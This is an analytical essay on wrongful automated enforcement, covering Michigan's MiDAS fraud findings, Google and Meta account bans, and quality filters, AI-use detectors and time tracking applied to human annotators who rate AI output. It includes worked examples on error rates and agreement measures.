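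The system then sent the claimant an online multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the facts behind the suspicion. The agency had programmed MiDAS with logic trees, and *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a later ruling, explains that certain answers, or failure to return the questionnaire, led to a finding of fraud. Many people had an innocent reason for not responding. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants in a separate state lawsuit, said in a news report collected by the AI Incident Database that questions went to the online accounts of people who no longer received benefits. Those people presumably had little reason to log in.

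A fraud finding ended the person's benefits immediately and added a penalty of four times the disputed amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal before the debt went to collection, according to testimony in the trial court opinion *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, published by FindLaw. MiDAS then automatically mailed monthly notices and arranged for the state to seize tax refunds. The head of the collection unit testified that she had no power to stop this. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

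Even a prompt appeal did not always help. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. It eventually reviewed the information he had submitted, found that he had been eligible, and voided the finding on 30 September, almost ten months after making it.

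### What the 93% error rate covers

The most often quoted figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It dates from December 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported on an official check of some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state had re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud.

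That first batch was not a random sample, because the cases reviewed in 2016 were ones the computer had decided alone, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had left about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement for the following year. Its final results, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017), cover every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

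| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both together | 62,784 | about 70% |

The best estimate for the whole period is therefore about 70%. The 93% figure comes from an early batch of computer-only cases. If that batch is part of the 40,195 cases, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

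The reversal rate for investigators' cases was 44%, about half the rate for the computer's. This comparison can't isolate the investigators' effect, because the cases referred to them may have differed from the others and the agency described their involvement only as "some level". But it suggests that adding a person to the process doesn't correct a bad rule if that person accepts the rule's output as evidence.

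In most of the reversals, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had detected a real discrepancy in those cases, and the error was inferring dishonesty from it. Other reversals came from averaging wages, which accounted for 72% of reversals when the agency was about halfway through the cases with staff involvement. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some reversals therefore meant only that the agency could not support its accusation, and a few of the people cleared may have cheated.

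Another 15% of the reversals in that batch happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In a further 7.5%, the agency had received the relevant information after its decision but had not acted on it.

The number of victims is uncertain. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. But in May 2017, the agency gave 40,000 as the total number of people whose cases were under review, and by August that total had risen to 49,910.

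### Why the errors lasted, and how the litigation ended

MiDAS decided fraud cases on its own for almost two years. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in 2014, said she had known of no real problems. Around August 2015 she ordered the automatic findings stopped, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The Department of Labor told her the next month that every fraud finding requires a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make one. She replied that the regulations contained no such limit.

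Appeals might have exposed the problem earlier, but poor notice reduced their number. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

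Michigan began refunding $20.8 million in 2017 and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A settlement in a federal lawsuit that year made the end of computer-only fraud findings binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

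Compensation for the harm itself took longer. Bauserman and others had sued in 2015, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants had to file within six months of first losing property, which excluded one of the three named plaintiffs. In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could seek money from the state for this kind of violation of their constitutional rights. A $20 million settlement followed, and a judge gave it final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on full repayment for everyone they were "able to properly represent", given the Supreme Court's limits.

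The claimants in *Cahoo* were less successful. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that their allegations described a due process violation, but in 2023 it ruled for the agency's supervisors because the procedures had not violated any clearly established law.

Later, during the pandemic, Michigan's agency recorded a very large number of fraud investigations, and rules in MiDAS helped it close most of them. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that, according to an audit, about 800,000 were still open in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of those. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but an open investigation that stops payments harms an honest claimant much as a wrong finding does, for as long as it lasts.

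### A Google account locked during an identity check

On 28 November 2026 Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity had blocked him from using its models until he proved his identity, and that the ban arrived while he was trying to do so. In the notice, Google claimed that a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Dunnagan had opened it himself a few years earlier as a secondary account.

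Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that using Google's AI tools could cost them their email. Google restored the account within a day. In a statement on 30 November, it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that "has nothing to do with AI usage", and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abusive accounts. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also attributed the lockout to security signals.

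Dunnagan later gave a more specific cause, which the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA relayed from Ars Technica in *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026). He had activated a free trial that someone had given him on an account that had been inactive for a long time. Sudden activity on a dormant account can mean that it was stolen or that its owner has found a use for it, and behaviour alone may not distinguish the two. Dunnagan had originally suspected Antigravity, which played no part in the ban, and acting on that guess would have led him to avoid the tool needlessly.

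Google's main remedy was to expand the use of text-message codes so that more people can unlock a suspended account themselves instead of waiting for a manual appeal. The option will not be available in every case, and users need a verified phone number on the account. This reduces the harm from each false positive but not the number of them, although Google said it was also reviewing the detection system.

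The same weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, said that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays its creators. Sharma points out that Andersen did not say he had lost his whole Google account.

Some wrongful suspensions are corrected without an appeal. In June 2026 Google (2026) reported on its status page that some users of Google Voice, its telephone service, had been suspended. Engineers rolled back the software and reinstated the accounts, and the incident lasted just over five hours. Google corrected the suspensions quickly because it recognised a common fault and reversed its effects for everyone. Bauserman, by contrast, had to prove his own case while the same rule continued to produce findings against other people.

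### Meta's bans and the difficulty of reaching a person

In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over more of the enforcement of its rules on Facebook and Instagram, including decisions on appeals. Later that year it cut thousands of jobs, including those of some people who had been making these decisions. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation into what happened to some users.

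Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on the two services. Meta flagged her accounts in March for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. If the hackers had posted the material, the detector may have correctly flagged the account but wrongly implicated Rodney.

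More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The signatures show discontent but not how many bans were wrongful. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so those cases are weak evidence about the new tools.

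Meta's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the staff made and whether the 13% refers to mistakes per decision or in total. If it is per decision, a system that makes 15% more decisions than the staff did would make about as many mistakes as they did. The comparison covers only how often the tools err, but Hanson also complained that no person would look at her case afterwards.

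Platforms have a strong reason to automate. According to PPC Land's *Google Ads improves accuracy of account suspensions*, Google suspended more than 700,000 advertisers' accounts in 2024 for scams that used AI-generated imitations of public figures, and reports of such scams fell by 90%. Staff could hardly investigate so many accounts one at a time. But even if only 1% of those suspensions were mistaken, more than 7,000 advertisers would have needed a working appeals process.

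### Why reversals do not give the false-positive rate

Platforms often publish counts of suspensions, appeals and reversals, but dividing reversals by suspensions gives an unreliable error rate for several reasons. For example, a hypothetical platform has 10 million honest users and suspends 100,000 accounts, 20,000 of them by mistake. One in ten of the people wrongly suspended appeals, and the platform grants half of those appeals, which makes 1,000 reversals. The calculation gives an error rate of 1%, although 20% of the suspensions were mistakes.

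| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals divided by suspensions | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% |
| Share of suspensions that were wrong | 20,000 / 100,000 | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20,000 / 10,000,000 | 0.2% |

From the published counts, 1% of suspensions would appear to be wrong, when the true share was 20%. Most of the people wrongly suspended never appealed, and half of those who did were wrongly rejected. The 1% is also five times the false-positive rate, because that rate is a share of all honest users, including those never suspended.

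MiDAS provides a real example because Michigan later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, dividing reversals by findings would have given an error rate of only 7%, but the later review reversed 70% of the remaining cases. The success rate of appeals would have overstated the error rate. The auditor found that 92% of appeals overturned the fraud finding, but people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

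The 93% and the 70% are shares of findings that were wrong, so they correspond to a precision of 7% and 30%. None of these figures is a false-positive rate either, because that rate is the share of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged. If MiDAS had screened a million honest claimants and wrongly flagged 40,000, its false-positive rate would have been 4%, which sounds tolerable even though the harm would have been the same.

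Appeal statistics can also hide mistakes made during the appeal. If Hanson's ban was an error, the statistics would still count Meta's refusal as confirming a correct decision. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads boosts accuracy in advertiser account suspensions* reports that Google now resolves 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours, but that speed doesn't show the decisions are right, since refusing an appeal also resolves it. Properly estimating the share of wrong suspensions requires re-examining cases whether or not anyone complained, as Michigan did, though a random sample would be enough.

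### What carries over to reviewers

Unclear reasons for a flag are likely to harm reviewers in the same way. The MiDAS questionnaires did not explain the suspicion, and Google told Dunnagan that his account looked like a bot's without mentioning the long inactivity. An annotator told only that her work has "low authenticity" may stop checking sources in other tabs when the real cause was her network. Her reviews would get worse, and she would be no less likely to be flagged again.

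A wrong flag can also cut a reviewer off from several services if she uses one account for all of them. If Google suspended the account an annotator uses to sign in to a rating tool, she could lose access to both the tool and the email address where the client would send its decision on her appeal. A labour platform account may hold her earnings and her access to several clients, so one client's doubtful flag could end her work for the others.

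Delay may matter more in oversight work than it did in these cases. Michigan could repay Bauserman's money after ten months. A company that reinstates an auditor after ten months can pay her for the lost time, but by then it may have released the model she was testing, with any faults she would have found still in it.

The error rates of these systems do not apply to bot checks on human reviewers. Michigan's errors came largely from a faulty method of averaging wages and a habit of treating overpayment as fraud, and a bot check need not have similar flaws. Base rates, and therefore precision, also differ between unemployment claims, advertising accounts and rating tasks. The stakes are usually lower for an individual reviewer. A wrongly flagged annotator may lose a day's pay or her place on a platform, which is serious if the platform is her main source of income, but she does not normally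 face a fourfold penalty or a criminal charge.

Reviewers have one advantage over Michigan's claimants, because a client who doubts an annotator already has her ratings and explanations and can judge them by reading them. The Michigan agency needed weekly wage records from employers to settle many of its cases, and often could not get them.

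## Do quality filters remove careful annotators along with careless ones?

Quality filters do remove careful annotators, although nobody has measured how often. The filters mostly drop people who disagree with others, and an annotator who notices what others miss will disagree with them. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) ran common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had marked the spammers. On one dataset, at least half of the people each filter removed were not marked as spammers, at every cut-off. The other dataset contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, so some of the evidence concerns oversight workers directly. The research on checks for AI use covers survey participants, students and professional writers.

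### How filters score annotators

Few clients can read thousands of ratings, so they judge annotators by scores. The simplest method is to mix in gold questions, whose correct answers the client already knows, and drop annotators who get too many wrong. This works well for clear-cut items, but if whoever wrote the answer key overlooked a fault, an annotator who spots it is marked wrong. Time cut-offs usually drop people who finish too fast, so they pose little danger to slow reviewers. But when Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, the workers regarded minimum response times as biased and largely ineffective.

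Often there is no answer key, so the client can only compare annotators with each other. Suppose several annotators rate ten chatbot answers, and the majority calls eight of them safe and two unsafe. A spammer who clicks "safe" every time agrees with the majority on 8 of 10. A careful rater agrees that the two answers are unsafe but also finds faults in three that the majority called safe, so she agrees on 7 of 10. A filter that requires 75% agreement drops the careful rater and keeps the spammer.

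Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two sets of answers match, and p_e is the share that would match if the two were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of "safe" and "unsafe". The majority says "safe" 80% of the time and the spammer 100%, so p_e is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The spammer's actual agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. The careful rater says "safe" half the time, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is higher than the spammer's.

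Kappa can rank a careless annotator above a careful one. If the majority passes eight answers and calls two unsafe, an inattentive annotator who passes the same eight and one of the unsafe two gets a kappa of 0.62. A cut-off at 0.5 would keep this annotator, who missed an obvious fault, and drop the careful one, who found three hidden faults.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a statistical model with a competence parameter, θ, for each annotator. It assumes that an annotator gives the true answer with probability θ and otherwise spams, choosing answer a with some fixed probability ζ(a). The chance of seeing answer a is then

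P(a) = θ × [a is true] + (1 − θ) × ζ(a)

where the bracket equals 1 if a is the true answer and 0 if it is not. The model has no answer key either. It estimates the true answers, along with everyone's θ and ζ, from the labels alone.

Suppose the model's estimates of the true answers match the majority's. The careful rater said "unsafe" on three of the eight items the majority labeled safe, so (1 − θ) × ζ(unsafe) should be 3/8. She said it on both items the majority labeled unsafe, so θ + (1 − θ) × ζ(unsafe) should be 1. Subtracting gives θ = 5/8, or about 0.63, and ζ(unsafe) = 1, meaning that she always clicks "unsafe" when spamming. The model therefore fits the data best by treating the three problems she found as clicks made without looking. Even so, her θ is higher than the other two raters'.

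| Annotator | Agreement with majority | Kappa | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer, always "safe" | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Careful rater, finds three more faults | 70% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Inattentive annotator, misses one agreed fault | 90% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The three measures produce three different rankings from the same thirty clicks. Ten items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the choice of measure also matters in long tasks.

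CrowdTruth, a set of measures designed to tolerate disagreement, calculates each annotator's quality score by multiplying her similarity to other annotators, weighted by their quality, by her similarity to the combined labels. Both similarity scores give more weight to items on which annotators agree, so dissent on an ambiguous item lowers her score only a little. Because the scores depend on each other, the software recalculates them until they stabilize.

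Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) write in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that they use these scores to remove spammers, and that their aim is "not to penalize disagreement with the majority" but to find people who disagree constantly. The weighting serves that aim when many annotators are unsure. But it works against a careful rater who alone notices a fault, because dissent lowers a rater's score most on items where everyone else agrees.

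Their removal rule marks people whose scores fall more than one standard deviation from the task average, so the cut-off is not fixed. The researchers then check a sample by hand. If scores followed a normal distribution, about one annotator in six would fall more than one standard deviation below the average even if the crowd had no spammers.

### Tests on known spammers

These filters are hard to test because researchers rarely keep the answers of people they remove. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. The first is DICES-350, for which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) paid 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Every annotator rated every conversation, and the researchers marked 19 of the annotators as low-quality. The second is Huang and colleagues'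 survey, in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers responded to 16 opinion questions and 40 of the workers were marked as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues scored each annotator using MACE, CrowdTruth, average kappa against every other annotator, and random scores. They then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time and compared the result with the spam labels.

In these datasets, 85% of DICES annotators and 81% of survey respondents were not spammers, so a filter that removes nobody is correct for those shares. Removing an honest person lowers accuracy by as much as removing a spammer raises it, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%, or at most five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody, and no method did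 better than that on the survey.

Heavier filtering also distorted the data that remained. Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label after filtering with the average among all annotators not marked as spammers. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the two averages diverged under every method. On DICES, they diverged fastest under CrowdTruth. Most of the filters also reduced the variety of answers, a serious loss in a dataset meant to record how differently people judge safety.

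They say this happens because the methods target the wrong kind of spammer. They used entropy to measure how varied each annotator's answers were. Entropy is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and highest for someone who uses all the answers equally. In the ten-item example, the spammer's entropy is 0 bits, the majority's is 0.72 and the careful rater's is 1, the maximum for two options. Most of the real spammers had entropy similar to other annotators'. Those who stood out had very low entropy, so their answers were less random than those of honest annotators.

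Tests with artificial spammers confirmed the problem. Every method was good at finding spammers who answered at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets when the spammers always gave the most common answer. MACE caught all of these on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always chose it looked competent.

Kappa's failure on DICES is odd, because an annotator who always gives the same answer gets a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary, yet Fleisig and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to the high agreement that a constant answer earns. When two annotators both give one identical answer throughout, the formula becomes 0/0, and the ranking may have depended on how the software treated those pairs.

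The finding about real spammers is also partly circular. Aroyo and colleagues give spending suspiciously little time and labeling every conversation the same way as examples of low-quality work. Anyone removed for labeling every conversation the same way has an entropy of 0 by definition. Random clickers who took their time may have passed the check, in which case the test counted them as honest. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the spam labels may contain mistakes.

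### Dissent and care

Neither dataset shows that the honest people removed were careful. An annotator may disagree with everyone because she read more closely, has different values, or misunderstood the instructions. Fleisig and colleagues measured whether filters preserve differences of opinion, not whether they preserve good work. DICES could support a better test, since Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long annotators took and had a safety expert rate each of the 350 conversations. Researchers could use this data to check whether the honest annotators a filter removes took longer than the rest or agreed more with the expert.

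The problem may be worse in ordinary rating work than in these tests. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five people per conversation, compared with more than a hundred in DICES. With three annotators, one careful dissenter is outnumbered two to one, and the labels alone don't show whether the other two saw the fault and dismissed it or never noticed it.

An annotator who fails a filter may also lose access to other tasks. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection lowers her approval rate, and many clients set a minimum. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only people with a rate above 98%, so someone with two rejections in 100 tasks would not qualify. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes clients who reject everyone's work when the results disappoint them, sometimes after writing incomplete instructions, which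 lowers the approval rates of good and bad workers alike. Huang and colleagues' respondents were frustrated by unexplained rejections, which also leave a careful annotator unable to tell whether she made a mistake or was outvoted.

### Why clients need some filter

Keeping every annotator would also be a mistake. An AI company pays for human ratings because it wants judgements that do not come from a model. If annotators copy a chatbot's answers, the company is paying for human work but getting a model's output, and faults that models tend to overlook will go unnoticed. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that this matters most in preference and toxicity labelling, where human judgement is the standard. They cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarizing task had used a language model.

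Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted an increasing share of the preference labels used to train reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's answers the way people would. Between one-sixth and one-third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved. A client whose annotators rarely cheat can therefore use a lenient filter. But the standard accuracy measure barely moved as the signal weakened, so a client with many cheating annotators might not detect the damage with its usual tests.

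Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that targets copying instead of dissent. The client first has a language model label the items. Among items that got the same label from the model, it then computes, for each annotator,

score = (matches with a colleague on the same item) − (matches with a colleague's answer on a different item)

with both terms measured as shares. Someone who copies the model gives identical answers to all these items, so she matches her colleagues equally often in both terms and scores about zero. Someone who answers at random also scores about zero. A positive score requires knowing something that the model's label does not reveal and that other people also noticed. In tests with simulated cheats on real labelling data, this was the most robust of the methods they compared.

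The careful rater would still score zero, like a copyist, if the model's labels matched the majority's and nobody else saw the three faults she found. The method no longer penalizes her for disagreeing, but it can reward her only when at least one other person finds some of the same faults.

### Keystrokes, pasting and tab switches

Other filters try to detect AI use from how a person produced an answer. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, clipboard use and tab switches while 250 people answered a survey about drones. Because 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, doing so was too common to be strong evidence of AI use. They instead flagged people who copied text from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from outside, people who pasted at least once per open question, and people who admitted using AI. Their estimates of AI use, which differed greatly between Prolific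 and Mechanical Turk, depend on these rules.

They concede that the rules would misclassify someone who writes answers in a separate editor and pastes them in, but they consider this uncommon because browsers have spell-checkers. That assumption is reasonable for a five-minute survey. An annotator writing a long critique of a chatbot's answer, however, has good reason to draft it elsewhere, especially if the rating tool might time out and lose her work.

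Tab switching was a much worse signal. A rule that flagged anyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open questions matched the researchers' own suspicions for 79.9% of people. But the researchers suspected only 46 of the 199 people, so a rule that flagged nobody would have matched 76.9% of the time. The published accuracy and F1 score imply that the tab rule flagged 24 of the 46 suspected people and 18 of the other 153, or 12%. Participants were answering questions about their own opinions and had little need to look anything up, so that 12% would presumably be much higher among annotators who check facts.

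Completion time did not help identify the suspected AI users either. Their median was about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. An ordinary comprehension question worked better, with 67% of the suspected users answering correctly compared with 91% of the rest. Unlike a tab counter, such a question favors people who read the material carefully.

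*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the keystroke study on Prolific, added a manual check to its software filter. The software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer had characters. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether they could have typed it. The study's 9% are the people who could not have typed their answers.

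The comparison avoids penalizing people whom the software flagged because of a miscount, but failing it shows only that the text came from somewhere else. An annotator who pasted her own notes would fail. The study has other evidence that the group included real cheats. Its members were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, and their questionnaire answers were less consistent. They also outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but this is weaker evidence of cheating because someone who drafts and revises her answers before pasting them would also do well.

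Some published advice doesn't account for such people. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends tracking the clipboard because without AI "there is no need to copy instructions or paste answers". By contrast, Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns clients against adding their own typing-speed or screen-focus checks, which wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Prolific's own checks combine the same signals with others.

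Other advice on that page would get in a reviewer's way. Prolific suggests telling participants not to use "AI tools or external websites", disabling copy and paste, or showing the source text as an image. An annotator who avoided external websites as told could not check a chatbot's facts. If the source text were an image, she could not search it for a phrase, and a screen reader could not read it to her. Xu and Malkin advise against disabling paste because, when they tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

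Prolific's rules limit what a flag can do, but they are not entirely consistent. Prolific tells participants that a flag is a signal for the client to review and leaves no permanent warning on the account. On its page about preventing AI answers, it tells clients that its techniques, including authenticity checks, are not in themselves grounds for rejection. Yet clients can give "Failed authenticity check" as a reason for rejecting a submission. It is also unclear from Prolific's page for participants whether flags that a client has overruled count towards a temporary restriction. If they do, an annotator whose clients approve all her work could still temporarily lose access because she drafts in another window.

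### Detectors that read the text

AI-text detectors can check only written explanations because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a multiple-choice rating contains no prose to analyse. The detectors' reputation for bias comes largely from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), Liang's team ran seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written, while the detectors rarely misclassified essays by native speakers. AI companies recruit many annotators who write English as a second language, so a client that used such a detector could have dismissed much of its workforce.

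Some freely available detectors are still that bad. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with six detectors flagging more than 85% of the manuscripts and four flagging fewer than 1%. Professional editing by native speakers raised the rate for some detectors (in one case from 25% to 32%) and lowered it for others (in one case from 17% to 8%), so an annotator who polished her English could not know whether it would help her.

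Researchers have studied other groups less. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums, and the gap persisted when they cut every post to 300 words. The gap is small, and which forum someone posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic.

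Leading commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human-written passages at a threshold of 0.5. Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%, while an open-source detector flagged 95%. Epoch AI, a research group, tested June 2026 versions on 495 passages by established writers. Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, but Originality.ai flagged 19 passages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. An open detector had wrongly flagged 1,593 pages from that period.

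These results are good news for annotators, but the texts tested differ from what annotators write. An explanation of a rating may be only a sentence or two long. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the type of text. The false-positive rate also depends on how a client interprets the verdict. Both detectors can return "mixed" instead of "AI" or "human", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

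A detector's mistake can be hard to overturn. A freelance writer told Gizmodo that a client rejected his article after a detector scored it as 95% likely to be AI-generated. He sent the client his timestamped drafts but still lost the job, which had provided 90% of his income.

Annotators who use a chatbot only to correct their English are in the most difficult position. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) treats help with translation or wording as a form of contamination, because researchers may mistake the model's phrasing for the participant's. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstracts from 2013–15, but after an AI model lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags were correct in that a model had edited the text. That may be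 enough reason for a client studying how people write to exclude it, but a client assessing whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous needs the annotator's judgement, which may be entirely her own even if a model fixed her grammar.

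## How do time targets and activity tracking treat thorough reviewers?

Annotators whose ratings pass every filter can still lose money because of how long they took. Workers report that some AI contractors pay only for the minutes they expected a task to take, and that some tracking software counts reading as idle time. Most of the evidence comes from people who rate AI output, so it is more direct than the evidence on bot checks or fraud systems. But nearly all of it is their own testimony, and no contractor seems to have published figures comparing its slowest raters with its fastest.

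### One review under four systems

Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour, the median wage in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. She spends ten minutes on a task with an AET of five minutes. She reads two chatbot answers for eight minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard, then spends two minutes typing her verdict. Workers and software makers have described all four of the systems below.

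| System | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay capped at the AET | 5 minutes of work | $1.25 instead of $2.50 |
| Timer that expires at the AET | No completed task | $0 |
| Idle detector set to five minutes | 8 idle minutes | $0.50 if she loses the idle time |
| Activity percentage | 120 active seconds out of 600 | A score of 20% |

If pay is capped at a task's target time, someone who takes t minutes on a task with a target of T minutes earns T/t of the nominal wage whenever t is longer than T. Taking twice the target time, for example, cuts a $15 hourly wage to $7.50. A rater at the contractor Telus described such a cap to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The rater had five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasted three hours, and understood that any time beyond the five minutes would go unpaid. This is one worker's reading of the pay system, not a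 documented Telus policy.

Capping the paid time for each task at the average underpays even a worker of average speed. If half her tasks take three minutes and half take seven, she averages five, but she gets paid for only three minutes on the short tasks and five on the long ones, or eight minutes in every ten. A flat fee of five minutes' pay per task would cover all ten minutes, but it would also reward anyone who rushed every task in three.

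Task expiry is harsher because it can leave a worker unpaid. A former worker on Outlier, a freelance platform run by the data company Scale AI, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. The same worker did red-teaming in two-hour slots and earned nothing unless the model misbehaved within the slot. A red-teamer's hourly pay therefore falls as the model gets safer. If one slot in four succeeds, the pay for each success has to cover eight hours of work. Two hours of honest, unsuccessful attempts to break a model are useful evidence that it is robust, but they paid nothing. A worker close to the deadline therefore has a reason to submit a trivial failure.

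Idle detectors look for gaps in keyboard and mouse use. Hubstaff's *Idle Time vs. Unproductive Time*, a guide from a time-tracking software company, explains that employers can set the gap to 5, 10 or 20 minutes. In its example, someone reads a PDF for 12 minutes and then gets a notice that they have been idle for 12 minutes. They can discard the time or keep it on the timesheet with an idle label. According to Hubstaff's *Activity & tracking*, an employer can have the software discard idle time automatically.

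Hubstaff counts a second as active if the mouse moves or someone presses a key, and calculates the activity percentage by dividing the active seconds in a ten-minute segment by 600. In Hubstaff's own example, a person who reads four articles in ten minutes is active for 20 or 30 seconds, or 3–5% of the time. Nudging the mouse every four minutes would never trigger the idle detector but would leave the activity percentage below 1%.

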